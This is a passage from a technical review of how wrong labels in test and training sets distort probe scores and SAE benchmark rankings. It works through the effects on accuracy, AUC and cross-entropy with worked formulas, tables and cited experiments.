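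Weighting each group equally can also reduce the sampling error. With a correlation of 0.5 within groups, it raises the effective number of tasks from 30 to 54. But if the tasks were independent, it would lower the number from 113 to 67, because a group with a single task would count as much as the 21 phrases together. The choice also changes what the score measures, and there is no statistical way to decide whether two-word phrases should matter as much as all the other concepts.

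Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) discussed these problems for machine-learning benchmarks in general in *The Benchmark Lottery*. In one image suite, two tasks used the same pictures, which gave those pictures extra weight. Besides averaging by group, they describe ranking the methods on each task and averaging the ranks. This stops a few tasks with large differences from dominating the result, but a lead of 0.0001 then counts as much as a lead of 0.1. A variant gives the same rank to all scores within the same one-point band.

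They also tested how much rankings depend on the choice of tasks by ranking 55 models on every possible subset of an eight-task language suite. Across the 70 subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three. In another suite, dropping a single task moved a model from outside the top three to first place.

More recent benchmarks show the same problem. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) ranked ten models on 22 tasks of classifying brain activity from light measurements. Rankings from random sets of five tasks had a median correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking, but the 95% interval ran from 0.67 to 0.99. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the five tasks were also part of the full suite. Of the 45 pairs of models, typically only 2 differed significantly on five tasks. Using all 22 tasks raised that number to 15, which still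 left two thirds of the pairs unresolved.

A large suite can give a stable average even when no method is best on most of its tasks. In *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of 100 genomics tasks, the model with the most wins came first on only 20 tasks, and 15 other models came first on the other 80. Someone who needs latents for one kind of concept should therefore look at the scores for that kind as well as the average. An experimenter can check whether the overall ranking depends on the choice of datasets by dropping each dataset in turn and seeing whether the order changes. Dropping single tasks is a weaker check, because if one phrase task is dropped, the remaining 20 still give an SAE that is good at phrases nearly the same advantage.

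## What do wrong labels in the test set do to the score?

A probe is scored against labels that may be wrong. Keeping the probe fixed and changing only the test labels isolates the effect of these errors on the score. If every label has the same chance of being wrong, accuracy and AUC fall by a predictable amount, and the better of two probes still scores higher on average. Even then, the worse probe can score better on cross-entropy. Errors that follow a pattern can raise a probe's score and put the worse probe ahead on any measure.

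### Accuracy

A probe matches a label in a yes-or-no task when both are right or both are wrong. If the probe's true accuracy is a and each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + (1 − 2η)a

When 25% of the test labels are wrong (η = 0.25), a probe with a true accuracy of 95% scores 72.5%. A perfect probe scores 1 − η, or 75%, which is called the noise ceiling. A probe that guesses at random still scores 50%.

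*TamilEOT* (2026) estimates that 97.1% of the test labels are correct in a dataset on whether a caller speaking Tamil has finished their turn. That figure is a ceiling for the score, because a model that scored well above it would be agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. The best model reached 86.1%, so label quality did not limit its score. The ceiling is a rough estimate, based on one listener's verdicts on 197 clips, and three of those verdicts turned out to be wrong.

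When several people label each item, their disagreements can be used to estimate a ceiling on the score. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates the ceiling from half of each item's annotators and scores the classifier against the other half, so that the ceiling isn't fitted to the quirks of the labels used for scoring. If a classifier beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper treats this as a warning of leaked test labels, a mismatch in procedure or a ceiling set too low, rather than as superhuman performance.

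### Cross-entropy

Probe loss is computed on the same labels used to fit w and b. With 10% of labels flipped in a balanced task, the best probe on a perfect latent therefore outputs 0.9 or 0.1, and its loss is 0.325 nats. A latent that is right 90% of the time gets the same loss on clean labels, so the score can't distinguish a flawed latent from flawed labels. On the flipped labels, the 90% latent is right only 82% of the time, and its loss is 0.471 nats. The gap in loss between the two latents shrinks by more than half, from 0.325 to 0.146 nats, while the gap in accuracy shrinks by only a fifth.

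A probe fitted on clean labels and then scored on noisy ones can do much worse. Let p be the probability it gives to the correct answer. Flipping the label changes the loss from −ln p to −ln(1 − p), so on average

measured loss = true loss + η × average of ln(p / (1 − p))

The added term grows with the probe's justified confidence.

| Probe | Loss, clean labels | Loss, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|
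| Always right, gives the correct answer 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.692 |
| Always right, gives the correct answer 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| Right 90% of the time, gives its answer 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.501 |
| Outputs 0.5 every time | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The first probe is perfect, but on the noisy labels it scores no better than a probe that ignores the activations, and worse than one that is wrong 10% of the time. It would still rank first by accuracy and AUC.

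### AUC and rare positives

The effect on AUC depends on how common the positives are. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, describe the corruption with two shares. α is the share of examples labelled positive that are really negative, and β is the share labelled negative that are really positive. They show that

measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2

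The measured AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random example labelled positive above a random example labelled negative. With probability (1 − α)(1 − β), both labels are right and this chance is the true AUC. With probability αβ, both are wrong and the chance is 1 minus the true AUC. Otherwise, exactly one label is wrong, so both examples belong to the same class and the chance is one half. Weighting each chance by the probability of its case and adding the results gives the formula.

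Suppose that 500 of 10,000 examples are positive and that 5% of all labels are flipped. Of the 500 positives, 475 keep their label. But 5% of the 9,500 negatives is also 475, so half of the 950 examples now labelled positive are wrong (α = 0.5). Only 25 of the 9,050 examples labelled negative are wrong (β = 0.003). A true AUC of 0.95 then measures

0.497 × 0.95 + 0.251 = 0.72

In a balanced task with the same flip rate, α and β are both 0.05, and the measured AUC is 0.905. The table shows the effect of a 5% flip rate at other class balances.

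| True positives in the test set | Wrong labels among those marked positive | Measured AUC, true AUC 0.95 | Measured AUC, perfect probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.905 | 0.950 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.866 | 0.907 |
| 10% | 32% | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.724 | 0.749 |
| 1% | 84% | 0.572 | 0.580 |

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) gives a simpler formula, η + (1 − 2η) × true AUC. It assumes balanced classes, so it would give the wrong value, 0.905, in the case with 5% positives.

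When positives are rare, nearly all the distortion in the score comes from negatives that annotators mark as positive. Suppose 5% of the examples are positive and the probe's true AUC is 0.95. If annotators wrongly mark 5% of the negatives as positive and make no other errors, the measured AUC is 0.731. If they instead miss 5% of the positives, it is 0.949.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, found the same asymmetry in simulations of radiology labels written by a language model. In one simulation, 10% of patients had the disease, and the labeller found every real case but also marked 10% of healthy patients as ill. Among 10,000 patients, that gives 1,000 correct positive labels and 900 false ones. A perfect diagnostic model then appears to find only 1,000 of 1,900 cases, or 53%. (The abstract attributes the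 53% to a labeller that wrongly marks 5% of healthy patients, but that would give 69%.) When 90% of patients have the disease, cases the labeller misses instead make the model seem to raise many false alarms.

### Labels on ambiguous items

Some labels are uncertain because the item has no clear answer. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) distinguishes this uncertainty from "noise", a word it uses only for errors that the labelling process adds. Both lower the best score a probe can reach, but by different amounts.

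Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, calculate the highest possible AUC from soft labels, which give the probability that each item's label is yes. Their formula can be used to compare two balanced tasks with a best possible accuracy of 90%. In one, each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. In the other, the labels of 80% of the items are certain, and annotators choose yes or no with equal probability for the remaining 20%.

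| Source of uncertainty | Highest accuracy | Highest AUC | Lowest cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of labels flipped at random | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 20% of items labelled by coin toss | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.139 |

A probe can reach the second row's AUC by scoring ambiguous items below the clear positives and above the clear negatives. Only pairs of ambiguous items are then ranked by chance. It can't do this for random flips, because the activations don't show which labels were flipped. An accuracy ceiling therefore can't be converted into an AUC ceiling without knowing where the errors are.

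The true ceiling of a real dataset is unknown, so Ushio and colleagues test methods of estimating it by adding label noise. If they replace a share ν of the labels with random ones in the same proportion of positives, the AUC ceiling must change from A to (1 − ν)A + ν/2. In the coin-toss task, replacing 20% of the labels would lower the ceiling from 0.98 to 0.884. A method is unreliable if its estimates don't follow this rule.

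### How many more examples a comparison needs

When label errors are random and occur at the same rate η in both classes, the expected accuracy gap between two probes is multiplied by 1 − 2η. For example, if one probe has a true accuracy of 95% and the other 93%, the expected gap falls from 2 points to 1 at η = 0.25.

The number of items on which the probes disagree doesn't depend on the labels. Each of these items adds a win for one probe or the other, so label errors weaken the signal but leave the random variation almost unchanged. With true gap d and disagreement rate q, the number of test examples for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level is about

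n = 7.84 × [q / ((1 − 2η)²d²) − 1]

| Flip rate | Expected gap (points) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 1,170 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 1,440 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1,830 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 4,700 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 29,400 |

The number of test examples needed grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − 2η)², where η is the fraction of labels flipped. That factor is 1.6 at a 10% flip rate and 4 at 25%. The test sets used by Kantamneni and colleagues averaged 1,945 examples, which would be enough at 10% but not at 25%.

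These figures assume that both probes are tested on the same items. Where the probes agree, a wrong label changes both scores equally, so the difference between them stays the same. With a separate test set for each probe, the experimenter would need about 7,700 examples in each set at a 10% flip rate.

The label errors in a published test set are fixed, so even random errors can permanently favour one probe. With 1,000 examples, the probes above disagree on 60 items, and the better one is right on 40 of them. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, there is about a 5% chance that the worse probe gets the higher score. Rerunning the evaluation with new random seeds wouldn't reveal this, because the labels stay the same.

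Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), estimated how large such an accidental gap can be. They assumed that annotators always agree on easy items and guess at random on hard ones. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, up to 125 of those agreements could be luck, at 95% confidence. They calculated that two equally good classifiers could then differ by up to 35 items, or 3.9% of the 900. The 35-item limit comes from a very cautious inequality, and the usual normal approximation gives about 16 items, or 1.8%. The calculation also assumes that the classifiers guess independently on hard items. Two probes that read the same activations probably make many of the same guesses, which would reduce the gap further.

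### Different error rates in different classes and tasks

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) sorts models of label noise by whether errors are completely random, depend on the true class or depend on the input. When errors depend on the class, measured accuracy can rank two probes wrongly. Suppose annotators miss 30% of positives in a balanced task but never mislabel a negative. Probe A is right on 95% of positives and 85% of negatives, and probe B is right on 80% and 97%. A's true accuracy is 90% and B's is 88.5%, but A's measured accuracy is 76.5% and B's is 79.5%, because many of the positives A correctly detects are labeled negative and count as false alarms.

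AUC avoids this problem because the formula of Menon and colleagues applies the same α and β to every probe. Balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes, also avoids it. In this example it is 19.2% for A and 20.4% for B, which ranks them correctly. Menon and colleagues give strong evidence that balanced error is essentially the only threshold-based measure an experimenter can minimise on corrupted labels without knowing the labels' error rates.

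A suite average can go wrong even if the errors within each task are completely random, because tasks with more errors count for less. Here SAE A is better on average, but SAE B gets the higher score:

| Task | Flip rate | A, true | B, true | A, measured | B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Second | 25% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Average | | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.805 | 0.81 |

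A's lead on the second task shrinks from 6 points to 3, while B's lead on the first stays at 4. In effect, the noise gives the second task half the weight of the first.

The ceilings also differ, so the average has no natural maximum. A perfect SAE would average 0.875 across these two tasks. With AUC, two tasks with the same flip rate would still have different ceilings if positives were rarer in one of them. With probe loss, if ten of 61 balanced tasks had 10% wrong labels, a perfect SAE would still have an average loss of 0.053 nats. That is about nine times as much as the average loss would fall if an SAE gained a latent that is right 90% of the time on one task.

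### Errors that depend on the input

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 comments, half are toxic. Annotators label every toxic comment correctly, but also mark harmless comments as toxic if they contain swear words.

| Kind of comment | Number | Correct answer | Annotators' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, with swear words | 350 | toxic | toxic |
| Toxic, without swear words | 150 | toxic | toxic |
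| Harmless, with swear words | 100 | harmless | toxic |
| Harmless, without swear words | 400 | harmless | harmless |

A probe that learned the concept gets all 1,000 right, one that learned the annotators' rule gets 900, and one that detects only swear words gets 750. The next table shows their accuracy against correct labels, labels with 100 random errors, and the annotators' labels, which also have 100 errors.

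| What the probe learned | Correct labels | Random errors | Annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| The annotators' rule | 90% | 82% | 100% |
| Swear words only | 75% | 70% | 85% |

The probe that learned the annotators' bias, and so detects swear words, scores 10 points higher than the probe that learned toxicity. Its measured accuracy is also 10 points above its true accuracy, which matters when someone is looking for an SAE latent that matches toxicity. All three annotators in a panel could share this bias and agree on every comment, so their agreement wouldn't show that the labels are correct.

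For any pattern of errors in a yes-or-no task,

measured accuracy = a − η + 2s

where s is the share of items on which the probe and the label are both wrong. The concept probe has s = 0, and the probe that learned the bias has s = 0.1. A probe measures above its true accuracy whenever it repeats more than half of the label errors. A true lead of 2 points disappears if the rival repeats just 10 more of the label errors per 1,000 items, so even a dataset with 99% correct labels can rank two close probes wrongly.

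A probe can learn the annotators' bias if it trains on labels from the same annotators. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), simulated this with a small neural network that learned to predict five labels. When the simulated annotators made random mistakes, the network's measured accuracy was lower than its true accuracy. When they overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy could be too high. Where the input predicted the correct label only weakly, this happened even when the annotators' chance-corrected agreement was above 0.8, a level many researchers treat as reliable.

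The overall error rate is a poor measure of how much wrong labels distort a result. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated three annotators recording side effects in a drug trial. The annotator who made random errors produced an estimated effect of 0.62, which was too low. The other two were more accurate overall but missed side effects mainly in one group of patients, and their estimates were 0.37 and 1.43.

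Automatic labels can have such patterns too. Ielanskyi and colleagues examined methods for predicting whether a language model's answer is correct, a task that researchers also give to probes. Common implementations of BLEU, a measure of word overlap, return zero for answers of fewer than four words, and those of ROUGE-2, a similar measure, return zero for answers of fewer than two. Most reference answers in the datasets had only one or two words, so many correct answers would count as wrong because they were short. A probe that detected length could score higher as a result. When Ielanskyi and colleagues graded each method in the way that favoured it most, answer length alone ranked in the top three 56% of the time, compared with 31% when they averaged over several language-model judges.

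Averaging over judges helps only as far as their errors differ. *JABER* (2026) notes that judges from the same model family, or with similar prompts, can make similar mistakes, such as favouring longer responses. Agreement between them may therefore reflect a shared bias rather than a correct label.

Evidence from real test sets suggests that systematic label errors are common but don't always change the overall ranking of models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that most of the errors they confirmed were systematic. Correcting them left the ranking of 34 image classifiers on ImageNet largely unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, correcting the labels moved NASNet, a large model, from 1st place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first.

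In a yes-or-no task, such a reversal would be automatic, because every prediction that matched a wrong label becomes a mistake once someone corrects the label. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a model can miss both the original and the corrected label, and the reversal is therefore some evidence that the larger models had learned the labellers' mistakes. But the way the errors were found may exaggerate the reversal. Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to flag suspicious labels, and the corrected labels were its suggestions that human reviewers confirmed. This favours models whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's, and ResNet-50 itself came second on the corrected labels.

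## What do wrong labels in the training set do to the probe?

When label errors are random, a probe trained on enough examples usually still learns close to the right boundary. With thousands of input dimensions and few examples, it can fit the errors, and its accuracy on correct test labels can fall by tens of points. A stronger penalty on the weights prevents much of that loss. When the errors follow a pattern, the probe can learn the pattern, so neither more data nor a stronger penalty reliably helps.

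### Unlimited data

Suppose an example has a true probability p of being positive, given its activation, and each label has the same chance η of being wrong. The example gets a positive label if it is positive and keeps its label, or if it is negative and its label flips:

P(labelled positive) = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

At p = 0.5 this equals 0.5 for any η, so the boundary between yes and no stays where it was and only the confidence shrinks. With 10% of labels flipped, a true probability of 0.99 becomes 0.892, and no probability can exceed 0.9.

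Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, cover the case where the two classes have different error rates. If annotators miss a share m of the positives and wrongly mark a share f of the negatives as positive, then

P(labelled positive) = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)p

As long as m + f is below 1, this still rises with p, so the examples keep their order and the AUC doesn't change. The boundary does move, because the expression now reaches 0.5 at

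p = (0.5 − f) / (1 − m − f)

Suppose an example has probability p of being positive. If annotators miss 30% of positives and make no other errors, the probability that it is labeled positive is 0.7p, which reaches 0.5 only at p = 0.714. A probe that learned this probability perfectly would classify an example with a 65% chance of being positive as negative. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.714 would lower accuracy from 75% to 70.4%. The loss would be smaller for an easy concept, because few examples would fall between those two values.

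The experimenter can undo the shift by lowering the probe's threshold to (1 − m + f)/2, which is 0.35 here. Natarajan and colleagues instead weight training errors by 0.65 on examples labelled positive and by 0.35 on the rest. Both fixes depend on the error rates, which are usually unknown. Natarajan and colleagues suggest choosing the weights by cross-validation, which they did on noisy labels in their experiments. But by their theory, unweighted accuracy on noisy labels is highest at the shifted boundary, so with enough data cross-validation would tend to pick equal weights and leave the shift in place. Choosing the weights on a small set of correctly labelled examples would be safer.

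### When the probe has to be linear

These results describe the best possible classifier, which a linear probe may be unable to match. Natarajan and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that a broad family of methods with convex losses is ill-suited to random label noise. A small constructed example shows that logistic regression can fail in the same way.

Suppose each activation has two numbers. A quarter of the positives are at (1, 0), a quarter at (0.05, 0.25) and half at (0.05, −0.05), and the negatives are the same points with both signs flipped. The first number alone separates the classes perfectly. With 10% of labels flipped and unlimited data, logistic regression without a penalty learns weights of about 2.9 and 3.5. The positives at (0.05, −0.05) get a score of about −0.03, so the probe misclassifies them and the matching negatives, which together are half of all examples.

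The flips cause this by changing the probe's target. Every positive now has a 90% chance of a positive label, which corresponds to a score of ln 9, or about 2.2. No linear function gives 2.2 at all three places, so the probe fits the other groups at the expense of the one closest to the boundary.

A probe that uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes avoids the problem. With α and β again the shares of wrong labels among examples labelled positive and negative, the flips mix the two averages, so that on average

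measured difference = (1 − α − β) × true difference

The difference gets shorter but keeps its direction. In the example, this probe classifies every point correctly at any flip rate below 50%, given enough data.

Another remedy is to correct the loss. For a known flip rate η, Natarajan and colleagues replace the loss on each example with

[(1 − η) × loss on the given label − η × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2η)

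Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct label, whatever the probe predicts. For logistic regression it is still convex, so it is easy to minimise. But dividing by 1 − 2η magnifies chance variation, so the correction works best with plenty of data. On a medical dataset with 270 patients, a classifier trained with the corrected loss was 83% accurate with 20% of labels flipped and 57% with 40% flipped.

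### Random flips as lost examples

The mean-difference probe also makes it possible to calculate what flips cost when data are limited. Suppose activations have D dimensions and vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the averages of two equally common classes are 2s apart. With n training examples, the accuracy on correct test labels is approximately

Φ( s / √(1 + D/(Ns²)) ), where N = n(1 − 2η)²

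Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The flip rate η enters only by multiplying N by (1 − 2η)², so flipping labels has the same effect as shrinking the training set. Flipping 10% of the labels is equivalent to losing 36% of the examples, flipping 25% to losing 75%, and flipping 40% to losing 96%. The same factor determines how many test examples a comparison needs.

The table gives the accuracy for 3,500 dimensions and s = 2, where a perfect probe would score 97.7%.

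| Flip rate | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.8% | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| 10% | 90.3% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| 25% | 82.7% | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| 40% | 66.2% | 86.9% | 96.5% |

Flipped labels can also lead an experimenter to choose the wrong SAE latent. Kantamneni and colleagues choose latents by their difference in mean activation. Random flips shrink all these differences by the same factor, so the best latent still ranks first on average, but with few examples, chance can reverse the order. With 100 balanced examples and a quarter of the labels flipped, a latent that is right 90% of the time matches only about 70 labels. The best of 16,384 useless latents typically matches about 70 by chance, so chance also determines whether the experimenter picks the useful one.

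Label errors do more damage when positives are rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on 1 to 10 positives and 1,750 negatives. They found that using all the negatives generally worked better than using equal numbers of each class. They assume that someone has verified the positives. Without that check, if there were five true positives and 1% of the negatives were mislabelled as positive, 17 of the 22 examples labelled positive would be wrong. By the same reasoning as above, those 22 would be about as useful to a mean-difference probe as a single correct positive.

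### Fitting the errors

Logistic regression can do much worse than the mean-difference calculation suggests. To lower its loss on a mislabelled example, it can give weight to directions in which that example happens to be unusual. Those directions carry little information about the concept, so the extra weight adds random errors on new examples.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, measured this effect on three image networks. They froze each network and computed its activations on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object. They replaced 20% or 40% of the labels with a random wrong class. The activations had 512 dimensions in ResNet-18 and VGG-16 and 1,280 in EfficientNet-B0. The probes were logistic regressions with a standard penalty setting, C = 1, which for 5,000 examples is a λ of only 0.0001 in the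 notation used earlier. They tested the probes on 10,000 images with the original labels and repeated everything with three random seeds.

They then used principal component analysis, which needs no labels, to limit the probe's input to the directions along which the activations vary most. They tried 11 to 15 different numbers of directions, from two up to the full set. As a control, they projected the activations onto equal numbers of random directions, because having fewer inputs of any kind leaves a probe less room to fit errors.

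With clean labels, the probes on all directions scored 82.6% on ResNet-18, 80.7% on VGG-16 and 88.8% on EfficientNet-B0, and dropping directions gave essentially no improvement. With wrong labels, the results were very different:

| Network | Wrong labels | All directions | Best leading directions | Best random directions | All directions, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 73.6% | 79.0% | 76.0% | 80.6% |
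| ResNet-18 | 40% | 64.0% | 76.7% | 71.1% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 20% | 70.6% | 76.6% | 73.0% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 40% | 60.4% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20% | 68.3% | 86.1% | 80.2% | 87.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 49.0% | 85.0% | 76.0% | 85.9% |

On EfficientNet-B0, training the probe with 40% wrong labels cut its accuracy from 88.8% to 49.0%, and keeping only about 60 of the 1,280 directions brought it back to 85.0%. Keeping random directions instead gave roughly 40% to 75% of the improvement across the settings, so part of the benefit came from having fewer inputs and the rest from which directions were kept. In all three networks, the first 40 directions held at least 98.5% of the differences between the class averages. The later directions held much of the variation between individual images, which a probe can use to fit wrong labels.

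Wang and Zhang chose the number of directions that gave the best test accuracy, which makes the middle columns look better than they should. For a fairer comparison, they trained on 4,000 images and used the other 1,000, with correct labels, to choose the settings. The last column comes from this experiment. A probe on all directions with a tuned penalty did best in every case, beating even a probe for which they tuned both the penalty and the number of directions. They therefore recommend the method for diagnosing overfitting rather than fixing it.

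The tuned probe also shows that most of the original loss was avoidable. With 40% wrong labels and fewer training images, it came within 3 points of the clean result on EfficientNet-B0. The labels still contained nearly all the information the probe needed, but the weak penalty let the probe fit the errors. Probing studies also commonly use the default C = 1. Tyagi and Heimersheim used it for their main results because they had too few positives to set any aside for validation. They added no errors to their labels, so their results don't show how well that setting works with wrong labels.

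Another approach gives each training example its own parameter that can offset a wrong label, with a penalty that keeps most of these parameters at zero. *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (2013) tested this on simulated data with labels flipped at random in both the training set and the development set used for tuning. The method consistently beat standard logistic regression, by more as the noise increased, and did no worse when there were no errors.

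### Why 40% is worse with two classes

In Wang and Zhang's ten-class task with 40% noise, 60% of the labels are correct and the other 40% are split among nine wrong classes, at about 4.4% each. The correct label is therefore 13.5 times as common as any one wrong label. With two classes, all the errors fall in the same wrong class, so the correct label is only 1.5 times as common.

For K classes, the noise turns the true probability p of a class into

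η/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1))p

At η = 0.4, the factor in front of p is 0.56 for ten classes and 0.2 for two. With two classes, the factor falls to 0.56 at a flip rate of only 22%. Labels become useless at a flip rate of 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Wang and Zhang found that dropping directions gave no benefit at 20% noise and a gain of only 1.7 points at 40%, rising to 4.3 at 60% and 4.6 at 80%. The task's greater difficulty may also have affected these results, because the clean probe needs more directions to tell 100 classes apart.

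*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three language models to classify reviews as positive or negative after flipping some of the labels. The results fit the account above, although fine-tuning, unlike probing, changes the network itself.

| Model | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
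| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

All three lost at least 9 points between 30% and 40%. The high figure for Llama-2 at 30% is probably due to chance, so small differences in the table mean little.

### The test on 113 language tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes tolerate wrong labels better than ordinary probes. This was plausible because an SAE probe that uses 128 latents has far fewer inputs than a probe that uses the whole activation, and if those latents correspond to concepts, the SAE probe should have fewer ways to fit random errors.

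They flipped 0% to 50% of the training labels, in steps of 5 points, on all 113 tasks and left the test labels unchanged. At each rate, they compared logistic regression on Gemma-2-9B's activations with a probe on 128 of an SAE's roughly 16,000 latents. On average, the SAE probe was no better at any flip rate. They found no advantage on Llama-3.1-8B either.

The results for individual tasks in their appendix are more mixed. The SAE probe had the higher AUC on many tasks, and the share of tasks where it did so depended only slightly on the flip rate. But Kantamneni and colleagues note that on the tasks where it had the lower AUC, it did worse as the noise increased. The highest flip rate can't distinguish between the methods, because flipping half the labels at random leaves no information in them about the concept.

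The result agrees with Wang and Zhang's finding for images, where cutting the number of inputs helped only in comparison with a badly tuned probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tuned their baseline over ten penalty strengths spanning ten orders of magnitude, so the penalty could already limit how much the baseline fitted the label errors. They also had to select the SAE probe's latents using the wrong labels, a step the baseline didn't need.

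Some of the original datasets, such as CoLA for grammaticality, already contain errors, so labels can be wrong even at a flip rate of 0%. The test therefore measures the effect of adding random errors to the original labels.

### Choosing a method with wrong validation labels

In their other experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues used a procedure they call the quiver of arrows:

1. Train five kinds of ordinary probe: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.
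2. Choose the one with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC.
3. Add SAE probes to the set and repeat the choice.
4. Take the change in test AUC as the benefit of having SAE probes available.

This imitates someone who has to pick a method before seeing the test results. It fails if the validation labels are too noisy to show which method is better, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared two fixed methods in the label-noise test. They reasoned that a practitioner with such noisy labels would use whichever method had worked best elsewhere.

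A calculation shows how unreliable the choice can become. With 1,024 examples, their rule sets aside a fifth for validation, or about 205. Suppose two probes disagree on 12 of these, and the better probe is right on each with probability two thirds. If the experimenter picks the probe with the higher validation accuracy and settles ties by a coin toss, the chance of picking the better one is:

| Flip rate in the validation labels | Chance of picking the better probe |
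|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 59% |

A much larger validation set would solve the problem for uniform random flips, but not for errors that follow a pattern. Those errors can still make the wrong probe score higher, as they do in a test set.

Even with the two methods fixed in advance, noisy labels could still lead to a poor choice of penalty if each method chose it by validation AUC, as in the other experiments. Wang and Zhang avoided this by using 1,000 correct validation labels, so their tuned results show what is possible when such labels exist. Training directly on those 1,000 labels would be a useful further baseline.

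### A noisy probe as the yardstick

Wrong training labels can change an SAE's score, even if the SAE and the test examples stay the same, when the score measures how well latents match a trained probe. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, scored SAEs this way using 27 concepts defined by pairs of words, such as a country and its capital or a verb and its past tense. For each concept, they trained a logistic regression on the language model's activations to estimate the probability that the concept is present. They then found the latent whose exponentiated value had the highest Pearson correlation with that probability. An SAE's score is the average of these highest correlations across the concepts.

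Randomly flipping 5%, 10% and 15% of the probe's training labels, to test how much the score depends on the probe's quality, lowered the correlations slightly. The correlations stayed stable when the penalty became up to a thousand times stronger, at least with correct labels.

In theory, uniform flips shouldn't change this score. They turn the probability p into η + (1 − 2η)p, and a Pearson correlation doesn't change when one of its variables is multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. The fall must therefore come from the way the probe was fitted. Several concepts had very few word pairs, so the probe most likely fitted some of the wrong labels. With more pairs per concept, the score should become less sensitive to random flips.

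A small drop in correlation could change the order of the SAE designs if the drop differed between them by a few hundredths, since the average correlations of the four designs ranged from 0.70 to 0.77 on the largest model tested. A small drop that was equal for all SAEs would not affect the comparison.

### Errors that aren't random

The experiments above that measured the effect of wrong labels (on images, the 113 language tasks, the 27 word-pair concepts and fine-tuning) all flipped labels at random. The theory of Natarajan and colleagues allows different error rates for the two classes, but assumes that every example within a class is equally likely to be mislabeled. They leave errors that depend on the example to future work.

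If the error rates depend on the activation h, the formula becomes

P(labelled positive) = f(h) + (1 − m(h) − f(h))p

This no longer has to rise with p, so the errors can change the order of the examples as well as the boundary. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution in Feature Space* (2022) also concludes that the effect depends on where in the input space the errors fall.

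In the earlier example of toxic comments, annotators marked all 100 harmless comments with swear words as toxic. For these comments p is 0 and f is 1, so a probe that fits the labels perfectly predicts that they are toxic with probability 1, even with unlimited data. If annotators had made the same number of errors at random, a probe flexible enough to fit the probabilities would classify every comment correctly.

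The effect of wrong labels depends on how concentrated they are. If annotators had mislabelled only 40 of the 100 harmless comments with swear words, the best prediction for that group would be a 0.4 probability of being harmful, and a flexible enough probe would still classify the comments correctly. Once more than half of the labels in such a group are wrong, more data strengthens the probe's wrong prediction.

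The remedies for random errors may not help either. Dropping the directions with little variation works because the probe mostly fits random errors there. Swear words probably affect the activations strongly, so the probe could learn the annotators' bias from the directions with the most variation, and a stronger penalty would leave it in place. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which BERT coped well with synthetic label noise but got substantially worse with realistic errors that depended on the example. Experiments with random flips therefore probably understate the damage that the same share of natural errors would do.

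## How wrong are the labels in real probe tasks, and can scores be corrected?

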